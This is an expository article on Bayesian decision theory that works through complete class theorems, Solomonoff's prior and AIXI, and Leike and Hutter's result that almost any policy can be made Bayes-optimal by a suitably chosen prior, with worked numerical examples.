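# Bad universal priors and the rationalization of arbitrary behavior as Bayes-optimal

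## Objectives, priors and Bayes-optimal policies

In Bayesian decision theory, an agent chooses what to do using an objective and a prior. The objective ranks the possible outcomes from better to worse. The prior gives each hypothesis about how the world works a probability before any evidence has come in. The agent averages how well each option does across the hypotheses, weighting each hypothesis by its probability, and takes the option with the highest average.

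Several theorems show that, under conditions that vary by theorem, almost any behaviour is optimal for a fixed objective if the prior is chosen to suit it. Rationalizing a behaviour means finding such a prior, even if the agent never held it. Where rationalizing is always possible, an observer who knows only the objective can predict very little about what the agent will do. Some of the sharpest results concern AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and whose prior covers every computable environment.

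### One objective, two priors

An objective is a reward, utility or loss function that scores outcomes. It contains no beliefs about which outcomes will occur. Those beliefs are in the hypotheses, each of which specifies how outcomes depend on actions. A policy specifies how the agent acts in every situation it might meet, including those it never reaches.

Suppose that Ann and Bob each face a pair of doors and may open one. A reward of 1 lies behind one door and nothing behind the other, and both people simply want more reward. There are two hypotheses, "left pays" and "right pays". Ann's prior gives "left pays" a probability of 0.9, and Bob's gives it 0.1. To get the expected value of an action, multiply its score under each hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis and add up:

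- For Ann, opening the left door is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and opening the right door is worth 0.1.
- For Bob, opening the left door is worth 0.1, and opening the right door is worth 0.9.

Ann goes left and Bob goes right, though they want the same thing and neither has miscalculated. Each choice is Bayes-optimal, meaning best in expectation under a given prior and objective. Nobody can fault either choice without bringing in a prior of their own, because each is undominated, which means that no alternative does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one.

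Evidence can lead Ann and Bob to the same choice. Suppose hints arrive before the choice, and each independently names the correct door with probability 0.8. To get her posterior by Bayes's rule, Ann multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the hint under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This is easiest to calculate in odds. Ann starts at 9 to 1 for "left pays". A hint naming the right-hand door is four times as probable under "right pays", so one such hint moves her to 9 to 4 and a second to 9 to 16, at which point she switches to Bob's choice. If her prior probability for "left pays" had been 0.999, she would have needed five such hints, since 4⁵ = 1,024 is the first power of four above 999.

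If she had started at exactly 1, no number of hints would have moved her, because the alternatives would have had probability zero, and zero times anything is zero. So theorists usually ask for a full-support prior, one that gives every hypothesis in the class a probability above zero. Many Bayesians hold that the choice among such priors matters little in the long run. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the standard reply that differences between priors "wash out" as data accumulate. Ann's hints, however, were free, and she received them regardless of what she planned to do.

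### Value in an interactive environment

The usual framework for an agent that acts many times is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent takes an action $a_t$ at each time step $t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ lists all actions and percepts before step $t$. Leike gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

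A policy $\pi$ maps each history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Each hypothesis in this setting is an environment $\nu$, which maps each history and action to probabilities for the next percept. In some environments, a single action permanently ends all reward, and the agent cannot restart.

An infinite sequence of rewards can have an infinite sum, which would make policies impossible to compare. The theory therefore discounts rewards by giving each time step $t$ a weight $\gamma_t \ge 0$ such that the weights have a finite sum. The most common form is geometric discounting, where $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for some constant $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 44 steps carry 99 percent of the remaining weight; with $\gamma = 0.99$, the next 459 steps do. The weights may also fall to zero after some step $m$, in which case the agent has a finite lifetime and later rewards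 do not count.

The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} r_{t+2} + \cdots}{\gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} + \cdots}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything that may follow $h_{<t}$ when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$.

The value of $\pi$ in $\nu$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards from this point on, divided by the remaining discount weight. The division keeps every value between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call an environment with reward 1 forever "heaven" and one with reward 0 forever "hell". Under their "dogmatic prior", any departure from a chosen policy probably leads to hell, which gives the agent a reason to follow that policy. They also assume finitely many actions and percepts,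 which helps guarantee that every environment in their class has an optimal policy.

The objective consists of the discount weights and the aim of making the discounted sum of rewards large. It contains no information about which actions bring reward, because reward is part of the percept, and the environment determines percepts. The prior assigns probabilities to possibilities such as a lever giving reward, or all reward stopping forever once the lever is touched.

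Take a class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments and a prior $w$ over them. Their weighted average is the mixture

$$\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}),$$

where the double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which the environments assign no probabilities. Bayes's rule gives the posterior weight of each environment, $w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t}\|a_{<t})/\xi(e_{<t}\|a_{<t})$, and the value of a policy in the mixture is the posterior average of its values in the separate environments:

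$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

This is Ann's sum with policies in place of doors, and a Bayes-optimal policy maximizes it. Such a policy does explore, as Leike stresses, but only when the expected gain in reward from learning something exceeds the reward given up to learn it.

### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

The puzzle gave Ann two hypotheses, but a general-purpose agent isn't given any. To predict a sequence of symbols, Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 considering every computable pattern and giving more weight to the simpler ones.

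Simplicity here means having a short program, and measuring program length requires fixing a machine to run the programs. The theorist picks a universal Turing machine, which can imitate every other Turing machine when its input begins with a suitable piece of code. The chosen machine is called the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print $x$ and halt. Neth gives an example in Python, where a two-line program prints zeros forever but his program for ten zeros followed by endless ones takes six lines, so someone who favours short programs and has seen ten zeros will expect another zero.

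Solomonoff's prior turns this preference into probabilities. Feed the reference machine $U$ with coin tosses and ask how likely it is to print something that begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The sum runs over programs $p$ of length $|p|$ and excludes any that extend a shorter one already counted. A particular program of $n$ bits has probability $2^{-n}$, so each additional bit halves its contribution. Short programs dominate the sum, but every program that fits the data contributes to it.

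Hutter extended the construction to agents. His class contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, including all computable environments. A universal prior assigns positive weight to every environment in this class. The usual one sets $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats it as the natural choice. The universal mixture is the average of these environments weighted by a universal prior, and AIXI is the agent whose policy maximizes value in it. The theory assumes that the true environment is in the class, which is a weak assumption because the class is so large.

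No computer can run AIXI. Leike advises reading it as a description of a powerful learner that leaves out the details of its algorithms, not as a plan for building one. He notes that an agent with unlimited computing power could solve chess by searching the whole game tree, but an agent with limited computing power has to move while still uncertain about facts it could in principle compute. The probabilities it assigns to such facts before computing them are its logical prior.

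### The invariance theorem

AIXI, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents as a "parameter-free" model, still depends on the choice of reference machine. Neth contrasts a "natural" machine with a "gruesome" one, on which a string of zeros followed by ones has a shorter program than a string of only zeros. This can happen if the machine's language includes that odd pattern as a basic operation. After ten zeros, a predictor using the gruesome machine may well predict a one, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the natural machine.

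The invariance theorem limits the damage. Take two universal machines, $U$ and $U'$. Since $U$ is universal, some piece of code, a compiler, makes it imitate $U'$. Put the compiler in front of any program for $U'$ and the result is a program for $U$ with the same output. Hence

$$K_U(x) \le K_{U'}(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the compiler and does not depend on $x$. The same reasoning works in the other direction with another constant. So a change of machine alters program lengths by at most a constant, however long or complicated the string. The priors inherit this property. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) describes Solomonoff's priors as differing only by a multiplicative constant, which is to say that none of them ever falls below a fixed fraction of another.

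For a predictor, this limits the number of mistakes, as Leike shows. Suppose that a program of $\ell$ bits generates the true sequence, and that the predictor always guesses the symbol it finds more probable. When it guesses wrong, it has given the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so each error at least halves the probability of the true sequence so far. That probability can never fall below $2^{-\ell}$, because the true program always contributes that much to the sum. The predictor therefore makes at most $\ell$ errors, even over an infinite sequence. If $\ell$ is 200, the limit is 200 errors, and a machine that needs a compiler of 1,000 bits raises it to 1,200. The limit is still finite, and after the last error the choice of machine no longer affects the guesses.

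However, the constant can be very large, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the first thousand or million guesses, and Neth accepts that worries about the short run remain. His own objection is that Solomonoff's priors are uncomputable, and that every computable substitute must give probability zero to some computable sequence, such as the one whose every term is the opposite of what the substitute predicts. If two substitutes rule out different sequences, they may never agree.

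### From prediction to action

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) described AIXI as the extension of optimal passive induction to active agents. The main hope was that the optimality theorems for induction and for decision-making would generalize to AIXI, which would make it a universal model of rational agency with no parameters to set. The argument that bounds a predictor's errors relies on the predictor seeing the next symbol whether or not it guessed right, so each mistake supplies the evidence that corrects it. An agent, however, sees only what follows the action it took. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but in general not the value of actions it doesn't try.

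Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent opens one of two doors at every step, with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$. The left door always gives a reward of 0.5. The right door either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the agent assigns probability $p$ to its always giving 1. Staying with the left door has value 0.5. Trying the right door once, and returning to the left if it gives 0, has value $p + 0.45(1-p)$, which is higher only if $p$ exceeds 1/11. An agent that starts at $p = 0.05$ therefore opens the left door and receives 0.5. This reward is the same under both hypotheses, so the agent's posterior stays at 0.05 and it keeps opening the left door forever. If the right door in fact gives 1, the agent forgoes half of the available reward at every step and never observes evidence against its prior.

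That prior had full support, and the agent's calculation was correct. A more patient agent, with $\gamma = 0.99$, would have tried the right door at once. AIXI's class of environments is far larger than this pair, and its universal prior assigns positive probability to all of them. Does the prior's influence still fade with more evidence when that evidence depends on the agent's actions?

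## The complete class theorems

In the 1940s, statisticians worked out which behaviour a prior can support when an agent makes an observation and then a decision. If there are finitely many hypotheses and the agent may randomize, every undominated decision rule is Bayes-optimal under some prior. The proof is short and geometric, and each of its premises matters.

### Risk and dominance

A statistical decision problem has a set of possible worlds, one for each hypothesis. The agent sees an observation $x$, whose probability depends on the world $\theta$, and then takes an action $a$. A loss function $L(\theta,a)$ measures how bad the action is in that world. The loss is the objective with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Statisticians call the agent's policy a decision rule, written $\delta$.

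The risk of a rule in a world is its expected loss there:

$$R(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[L(\theta,\delta(x))\right].$$

The average is over the observations that may occur in $\theta$ and any randomization in the rule. It does not use a prior, so a rule has a separate risk in each of the $k$ worlds rather than a single score.

Take the two doors again, with one hint that names the correct door with probability 0.8, and a loss of 1 for opening the empty door. Four rules do without randomizing:

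| Rule | Risk if left pays | Risk if right pays |
|---|---|---|
| Always open the left door | 0 | 1 |
| Always open the right door | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the hint | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do the opposite of the hint | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Following the hint dominates doing the opposite, because its risk is lower in both worlds. Among the three rules other than doing the opposite, none dominates another. A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. A statistician who has found a complete class can ignore the rules outside it. The class of all rules is trivially complete, so the aim is to find a small one.

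Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed this theory over eleven years and recounted its history in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He introduced risk functions in a 1939 paper and recognized the connection with game theory in 1945. Erich Lehmann then introduced the concept of a complete class and found the smallest one for a particular family of tests. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved a far more general result: under weak conditions, for any rule that no prior makes optimal, there is a Bayes-optimal rule whose risk is no higher in any world. Two further papers, in 1947 and 1949, covered experimenters who decide after each observation whether to make another, and the book added the choice of what to observe.

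### The proof for finitely many worlds

Suppose there are $k$ worlds, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$, that every rule has finite risk in each, and that the agent may randomize. Let $\delta^*$ be an undominated rule. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives a full proof, in five steps, that some prior makes $\delta^*$ optimal.

1. Plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its $k$ risks. If the agent tosses a coin and uses $\delta_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\delta_2$ otherwise, its risk in each world is $\lambda R(\theta_j,\delta_1)+(1-\lambda)R(\theta_j,\delta_2)$. So every point on the line between two achievable points is achievable too, which means that the achievable points form a convex set.
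2. Enlarge this set by adding every point that is at least as bad in all worlds as some achievable point. The enlarged set $S$ is still convex, and the point $r^*$ that belongs to $\delta^*$ lies on its boundary. If $r^*$ were in the interior, one could lower all its coordinates a little and stay inside $S$, and then some rule would have lower risk than $\delta^*$ in every world.
3. At any boundary point of a convex set there is a supporting hyperplane, a flat surface (a line, when there are two worlds) that touches the set at that point and leaves the whole set on one side. Its normal vector, the vector perpendicular to it, has coordinates $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, not all zero, such that $\sum_j \pi_j s_j \ge \sum_j \pi_j r^*_j$ for every point $s$ in $S$.
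4. None of these coordinates is negative. Raising the $j$-th coordinate of $r^*$ by some $t>0$ gives another point of $S$, and putting that point into the inequality leaves $t\pi_j\ge 0$.
5. Divide each $\pi_j$ by their sum. The results, $w(\theta_j)$, are at least zero and add up to 1, so they form a prior. The inequality now reads

$$\sum_j w(\theta_j)R(\theta_j,\delta^*)\le\sum_j w(\theta_j)R(\theta_j,\delta)\quad\text{for every rule }\delta,$$

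and this is the definition of Bayes-optimality under $w$.

For the doors, the undominated points lie on two line segments, from (0, 1) to (0.2, 0.2) and from there to (1, 0). Many lines touch the set at the corner (0.2, 0.2). Their normal vectors correspond to the priors that give "left pays" a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and following the hint is best under all of these. Ann's 0.9 lies outside that range, which is why a single hint didn't change her choice. Doing the opposite of the hint has an expected loss of 0.8 under every prior, so no prior rationalizes it.

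The converse needs a full-support prior but hardly any geometry. Suppose a rule is optimal under such a prior and another rule dominates it. The dominating rule is nowhere worse and is better in at least one world. Since that world has positive weight, the dominating rule has a lower weighted sum, which contradicts the first rule's optimality. The lecture notes *Decision Theory* (2003) give the same argument for a countably infinite set of worlds. The argument therefore covers Hutter's class of environments, which is countable because every environment in it has a program. AIXI is undominated in that class, but this does not distinguish it if every other policy is undominated too.

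### Three actions in two worlds

Abram Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, illustrates the theorem with a problem that has two worlds, four actions and no observation. Action $a$ has utility 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, written (1, 10). Action $b$ has utilities (2, 2), and action $c$ has (10, 1). Each of these three actions dominates the fourth, which can be ignored here.

Let $p$ be the prior probability of the first world. The expected values are

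- $10-9p$ for $a$,
- $2$ for $b$,
- $1+9p$ for $c$.

The values of $a$ and $c$ add up to 11 whatever $p$ is, so the better of the two is always worth at least 5.5, and no prior makes $b$ optimal.

The theorem therefore implies that something dominates $b$. An agent that tosses a fair coin between $a$ and $c$ does, since it can expect 5.5 in each world. So does an agent that tosses a biased coin, as long as it picks $a$ with a probability between 1/9 and 8/9. Neither $a$ nor $c$ dominates $b$ on its own, because $a$ is worse than $b$ in the first world and $c$ is worse in the second.

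Suppose that $b$ were worth 6 in each world. No mixture of $a$ and $c$ reaches 6 in both, so $b$ is undominated, and some prior must make it optimal. This requires $10-9p\le 6$ and $1+9p\le 6$, which hold for every $p$ from 4/9 to 5/9. If $b$ were worth 5.5 in each world, it would be optimal only at $p=1/2$.

### What the premises contribute

If the agent could not randomize, nothing would dominate $b$ at its original value of 2, but still no prior would make it optimal, so the theorem would be false. Rougier (2017) allows randomized rules in his proof in *Statistical Decision Theory* for this reason. However, using the coin requires assuming that it has the same known probabilities in every world. This is awkward for Demski, who wants to argue for the use of probabilities without assuming any. He accepts that the assumption is central to the argument and sketches a way to do without it.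 A Bayesian agent never needs the coin, because the expected value of a mixture is an average of the expected values of its components, so at least one component does as well as the mixture. For example, the fair coin between $a$ and $c$ is optimal only at $p=1/2$, where $a$ and $c$ are equally good.

The theorem also takes the losses as given. Suppose the numbers in Demski's example are sums of money, and the agent's utility for a sum $m$ is $-1/m$, which makes it very averse to small sums. Then $a$ is worth (−1, −0.1), $b$ is worth (−0.5, −0.5) and $c$ is worth (−0.1, −1). The fair coin now yields −0.55 in each world, which is less than the −0.5 from $b$, and $b$ is optimal for any $p$ between 4/9 and 5/9. An observer who sees the agent take $b$ can't tell whether it has chosen badly or has a different objective than he assumed. Even among sensible choices, prior and losses are hard to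 separate, because they affect the decision only through the products $w(\theta)L(\theta,a)$. Doubling all the losses in one world has the same effect on choice as doubling that world's weight relative to the others.

Known observation probabilities also help to rule out behaviour. Opposing the hint was dominated only because hints were right four times out of five under both hypotheses about the doors. Demski removes this assumption by making the error in an observation part of the world. Each world then fixes both the paying door and the hint, which gives four worlds instead of two. Opposing the hint is now undominated, since it is the only rule that succeeds in both worlds where the hint is wrong. A full-support prior that puts 0.4 on each of those worlds and 0.1 on each of the others makes it optimal. Demski presents the change as easy and without loss of expressive power, which is true,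 but it also lets a prior rationalize behaviour that the original problem ruled out.

A further difficulty concerns the support of the prior. Step 4 of the proof shows that no weight is negative, and it leaves open that some are zero. Jessica Taylor, in a comment on Demski's post, gave a case in which one must be. An agent forecasts the probability $q$ that a coin will land heads, and pays the squared error, $(1-q)^2$ after heads and $q^2$ after tails. In one world the coin always lands heads, in the other always tails. Consider the rule that always forecasts 0. It has no loss at all in the tails world, where every other forecast has some, so nothing dominates it. But if the prior gives the heads world a probability $h$, the expected loss of a forecast is

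$$h(1-q)^2+(1-h)q^2=(q-h)^2+h(1-h),$$

which is lowest at $q=h$. Forecasting 0 is optimal only if $h=0$, that is, only for an agent that has excluded heads from the start.

Demski had claimed that every undominated rule is optimal under some full-support prior, and Rougier states the theorem that way for any finite set of worlds. Demski conceded the point, saying he had assumed a strict inequality where the hyperplane gives only a weak one. He suspected that his version would hold if the agent had finitely many actions, which is true if the possible observations are also finite in number. Suppose the agent may forecast only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The best forecast is then the one nearest to $h$, so 0 is optimal for every $h$ up to 0.05. The achievable risks now form a solid with flat faces and corners, and one can tilt a hyperplane that gives some world no weight until every weight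 is positive. With a continuum of forecasts, the boundary is curved, and only one line touches it at Taylor's point.

How much this matters depends on how close to optimal a rule has to be. Under a full-support prior with $h=0.001$, always forecasting 0 has an expected loss only one millionth above the minimum.

### Infinitely many worlds

When there are infinitely many worlds, an undominated rule may not be optimal under any prior, with or without full support. The standard example is estimating an unknown real number $\theta$ from a measurement $x$ whose error is normally distributed with variance 1. The loss is squared error. The obvious rule is to report $x$. Its risk is 1 whatever $\theta$ is, and no other rule dominates it. Under a normal prior for $\theta$ with mean zero and variance $K$, the Bayes-optimal estimate is $xK/(K+1)$, and its expected loss is $K/(K+1)$. With $K=9$, the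 estimate is $0.9x$ and its expected loss is 0.9, which is 0.1 less than the expected loss from reporting $x$. Reporting $x$ is suboptimal under every other prior as well, as Duanmu and Roy (2016) point out in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*.

In many such problems, the theorem holds again if the parameter space is compact. If $\theta$ must lie in a closed, bounded interval and all risks vary continuously with it, every undominated rule is Bayes-optimal. For problems without such a restriction, statisticians have broadened the definition of Bayes-optimality in several ways.

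One is to take limits. As $K$ grows, the estimate $xK/(K+1)$ approaches $x$ and the shortfall, $1/(K+1)$, approaches zero. Wald called a rule Bayes "in the wide sense" if its shortfall approaches zero along some sequence of priors, and he showed that under very general conditions these rules form a complete class. Some of them, however, are dominated. Charles Stein found that when a statistician estimates three or more such quantities together, reporting the measurements is still a limit of Bayes-optimal rules, but another rule dominates it.

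Another way is to allow an improper prior, whose weights add up to infinity. One such prior gives every stretch of the real line a weight equal to its length. Bayes's rule still yields a proper posterior, a normal distribution centred on $x$, and the best estimate is $x$. For many standard families of distributions, every undominated estimate is optimal under some improper prior. Duanmu and Roy list the drawbacks, which include "nonconglomerability", meaning that an agent's probability for an event can lie outside the range of the probabilities it would give that event after each possible observation.

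Duanmu and Roy themselves keep the prior a probability distribution and enlarge the number system. They use the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers and infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number). In the measurement problem, $K$ can then be infinite, which makes the shortfall of reporting $x$ infinitesimal. They prove that any rule with finite risk comes within an infinitesimal of the optimum under some hyperreal prior if and only if no other rule improves on it by some fixed amount in every world.

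*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) proves, without assuming compactness or continuity, that a rule is undominated if and only if it is optimal among ordinary rules under a prior that gives every world at least infinitesimal weight. Taylor's forecaster is optimal in this sense. If the heads world has infinitesimal probability $\varepsilon$, the best conceivable forecast is $\varepsilon$, but $\varepsilon$ is not an ordinary number, so the best ordinary forecast is 0.

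So full support returns, but in a weak form. If Ann had started with an infinitesimal probability for "right pays", each hint naming the right-hand door would have multiplied her odds for it by four, but the odds would have remained infinitesimal after any finite number of hints. In practice, the hints would have swayed her no more than if she had ruled that door out.

### Rationalizing and generating a policy

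*On Experiments* (2025) interprets the theorem to mean that choosing an undominated algorithm is equivalent to choosing a prior and minimizing expected loss under it. This is correct for finite problems in the sense that the two procedures can produce the same rules. It does not follow that an agent with an undominated rule has that prior or ought to have it. The proof constructs the prior from a rule that has already been chosen, and it would work the same way if the agent had no beliefs. Polson and Zantedeschi more carefully describe the prior as one that "rationalizes" the rule.

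Wald didn't take his theorem as a reason to hold a prior. He wrote that in many statistical problems we can't assume a prior exists, and that when one does, the experimenter usually doesn't know it. He discussed Bayes-optimal rules mainly because they appear in his theorems. He thought it reasonable for an experimenter without a prior to minimize the largest risk, as if Nature were an opponent, though he admitted that Nature can hardly be trying to do harm.

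This cautious agent shows how little a rationalizing prior may reveal. Faced with $a$, $b$ and $c$ at their original values, it maximizes the value it gets in the worse of the two worlds, and so tosses a fair coin between $a$ and $c$. An observer who applies the theorem will infer a prior of $p=1/2$. If $c$ is worth 4 instead of 10 in the first world, the agent picks $a$ with probability 1/4 and $c$ with probability 3/4, which gives it 3.25 in each world. The only prior that makes this mixture optimal is $p=3/4$. The agent's evidence about which world it is in has not changed. The inferred prior changed because the payoffs did, and the prior inferred from the first choice would not have helped the observer predict the second.

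A Bayesian has a good answer to this. Suppose that the agent faces both problems in the same world and that the payoffs add up. Its two coin tosses give it a total of 8.75 in each world, but taking $c$ in the original problem and $a$ in the altered one would have given it 11 in each. Each of its choices is undominated on its own, but the pair is dominated because no single prior supports both. Polson and Zantedeschi make the same point about data, noting that a forecaster can use an undominated rule at every sample size even though no single prior supports the whole sequence of rules. So the theorem applies most strongly to a complete policy. Even then, the cautious agent can avoid being dominated by treating the two problems as one and maximizing its worst-case total. It then also takes $c$ and $a$, which any prior between 1/2 and 3/4 would rationalize, although the agent used none of these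 priors to choose.

Taylor raised the general objection in the same discussion. Demski had applied the same geometry to collective choice, with people in place of worlds, so that the normal vector gives each person's weight in the group's decision. Taylor replied that this shows only that one can rationalize any undominated outcome as the maximum of a weighted sum of utilities, not that one can generate the outcome that way. Her example was Nash bargaining, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains. If two people who each get zero utility without a deal bargain over mixtures of the utility pairs (1, 10) and (10, 1), they settle on (5.5, 5.5). Equal weights make that outcome optimal, but they make every other mixture optimal too, so the weights alone can't select it. Taylor added that the criticism also applies to Bayesianism.

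Demski replied that he basically agreed and wanted to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the analogy would lead to. In another comment he suggested looking at bargainers with different notions of fairness, who sometimes have reason to turn down an outcome that would be better for everyone. A theory based on such cases might not require agents to accept every such improvement.

His concession does not undermine the argument from dominance, but that argument does not require anyone to adopt a prior. Someone who takes $b$, which is worth 2 in either world, would do better on average in both worlds by tossing the coin between $a$ and $c$. It does not follow that he should choose a prior and maximize expected value. With $p=0.1$ he would take $a$, which is worth less than $b$ in the first world. Rougier likewise warns statisticians that an undominated rule need not dominate the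 dominated rule they already use.

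## Environment classes in which no policy is dominated

By the complete class theorem, every undominated policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, so the policies that can be justified this way depend on which hypotheses are in the class. If the class contains one hypothesis, only the optimal policies for that hypothesis are undominated. Adding hypotheses can make policies that looked foolish undominated too.

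Suppose Ann may also stay outside. This earns nothing in either of her two worlds, so opening the left door dominates it. Now add a third hypothesis, under which both doors are empty and a guard pays 1 to anyone who stays outside. Then no policy dominates staying outside, and a prior of 1/3 on each hypothesis makes it optimal. An extra hypothesis can also create dominance, by breaking a tie between two policies. In Hutter's class of environments, however, no policy dominates any other.

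### The proof for computable environments

Leike and Hutter prove this in their Theorem 18 for any class that includes all of Hutter's environments. They call undominated policies "Pareto optimal". The proof starts with an arbitrary policy $\pi$ and the assumption that another policy $\tilde\pi$ dominates it.

The rival must then earn more than $\pi$ in at least one environment. So there is a history that both policies can reach, with some discount weight still to come, at which they choose different actions. Let $h'$ be a shortest such history and $k$ the time step at which the policies part. Now construct an environment $\mu$ as follows:

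1. For the first $k-1$ steps, $\mu$ sends the percepts recorded in $h'$, whatever the agent does.
2. If the agent's action at step $k$ is $\pi(h')$, then $\mu$ pays a reward of 1 at that step and at every later step.
3. If the agent takes any other action at step $k$, then $\mu$ pays 0 from that step on.

Both policies arrive at $h'$ with the same rewards. From there, $\pi$ goes to heaven and $\tilde\pi$ goes to hell, so

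$$V_\mu^{\pi}-V_\mu^{\tilde\pi}=\frac{\gamma_k+\gamma_{k+1}+\cdots}{\gamma_1+\gamma_2+\cdots}>0.$$

If the two policies first diverge at step 10 and discounting is geometric with $\gamma=0.9$, the difference is $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in $\mu$, which contradicts the assumption that it dominates $\pi$.

Leike and Hutter call $\mu$ a "buddy environment". It can be computed from just the finite history $h'$ and one action, so $\mu$ is computable even if $\pi$ is not. The argument extends to policies that randomize. If $h'$ is the shortest history where the two policies' action probabilities differ, then $\pi$ takes some action with higher probability than the rival policy does, and $\mu$ rewards only an agent that has followed $h'$ and then takes that action.

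Every policy remains undominated when the class of computable environments is narrowed to partially observable Markov decision processes with finitely many states, which are standard models in which the agent sees only part of the environment's current state. As Leike and Hutter note, $\mu$ belongs to this smaller class, because a machine running it needs only a counter for the first $k-1$ steps and two final states, one for heaven and one for hell.

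### Pareto optimality as a merit

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. He also used this property to argue for Bayesian predictors. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that no other predictor does at least as well as a mixture-based predictor in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter granted that Pareto optimality does not determine the mixture's weights, and he argued separately from Occam's razor for the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

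Even in prediction, Pareto optimality alone does little to identify good predictors if the task is to guess the next symbol and all errors count equally. Over any finite number of rounds, each predictor makes no errors on the sequence formed by its own guesses, while a rival that guesses differently anywhere on that sequence makes at least one. If the two differ only after some other run of symbols, the first predictor makes fewer errors on a sequence that begins with that run and then follows its guesses. Always guessing 0 is therefore undominated, although it is wrong at every step of a sequence of ones. Solomonoff's predictor makes only finitely many errors on that sequence, so the error bounds distinguish good predictors from bad ones where Pareto optimality does not.

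AIXI has no comparable bound on the reward it loses. Leike and Hutter mark Pareto optimality as "trivial" in their table of proposed optimality notions.

### A world that may end at any step

Being undominated is not the same as being Bayes-optimal. If priors can give some environments zero weight, every policy is trivially Bayes-optimal for some prior. For example, if an agent is certain that it is in heaven, an environment where the reward is 1 at every step whatever the agent does, it expects the same reward from every policy.

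A different prior makes a chosen policy $f$ strictly better than other policies. For each $N = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, let the environment $\nu_N$ send random percepts until step $N$, ignoring the agent's actions. At step $N$, it gives reward 1 if the agent takes the action that $f$ prescribes for the history so far, and 0 otherwise. It then stops producing percepts, which Hutter's class allows. Let $\nu_N$ have prior probability $2^{-N}$, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

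The agent's actions have no influence on the random percepts or on the date of the end. All they can affect is whether the last action matches $f$. Apart from a constant that is the same for all policies, the expected discounted reward is

$$\sum_{N=1}^{\infty} 2^{-N}\,\gamma_N\,\Pr(\text{the action at step } N \text{ matches } f).$$

Following $f$ maximizes every term. If the discount weights are all positive, any departure from $f$ after a history reachable under $f$ lowers one of the terms. The incentive to follow $f$ does not fade as the agent survives. Once the agent has reached step $n$, its posterior probability that this step is the last, and that its reward depends on matching $f$, is $2^{-n}$ divided by $2^{-n}+2^{-n-1}+\cdots$, which is 1/2 for every $n$.

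This construction works even if $f$ is uncomputable, because only finitely many histories are possible before step $N$ and a program for $\nu_N$ can store the required actions in a table. So for any deterministic policy, there is a prior over Hutter's class under which it is the only optimal policy, up to differences at histories it never reaches. The construction does not use the hyperplane proof.

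### Finite and infinite lifetimes

The prior just described assigns zero probability to most environments in the class. Whether a full-support prior can also make the policy Bayes-optimal depends on the agent's lifetime.

If the agent has a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, only finitely many histories matter, so a finite class of buddy environments is enough to include, for every policy and every rival, an environment where the policy does better. The argument of Theorem 18 then shows that no policy is dominated in this class, and by the complete class theorem, each policy is optimal under some prior. Since there are also finitely many actions and percepts, this prior can have full support on the class.

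The world-ending prior extends this to all of Hutter's environments. Take a lifetime of 10 steps with equal discount weights and two possible percepts. The departure from $f$ that loses the least expected value is a single wrong action at step 10 after one particular history. It loses $2^{-10}\times 2^{-9}\times\tfrac{1}{10}$, or about one part in five million. We can therefore spread one ten-millionth of the total weight over every environment in the class and leave the rest on the world-ending environments. The redistributed weight is too small to make any rival better than $f$. Leike and Hutter prove by a different method that, with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior.

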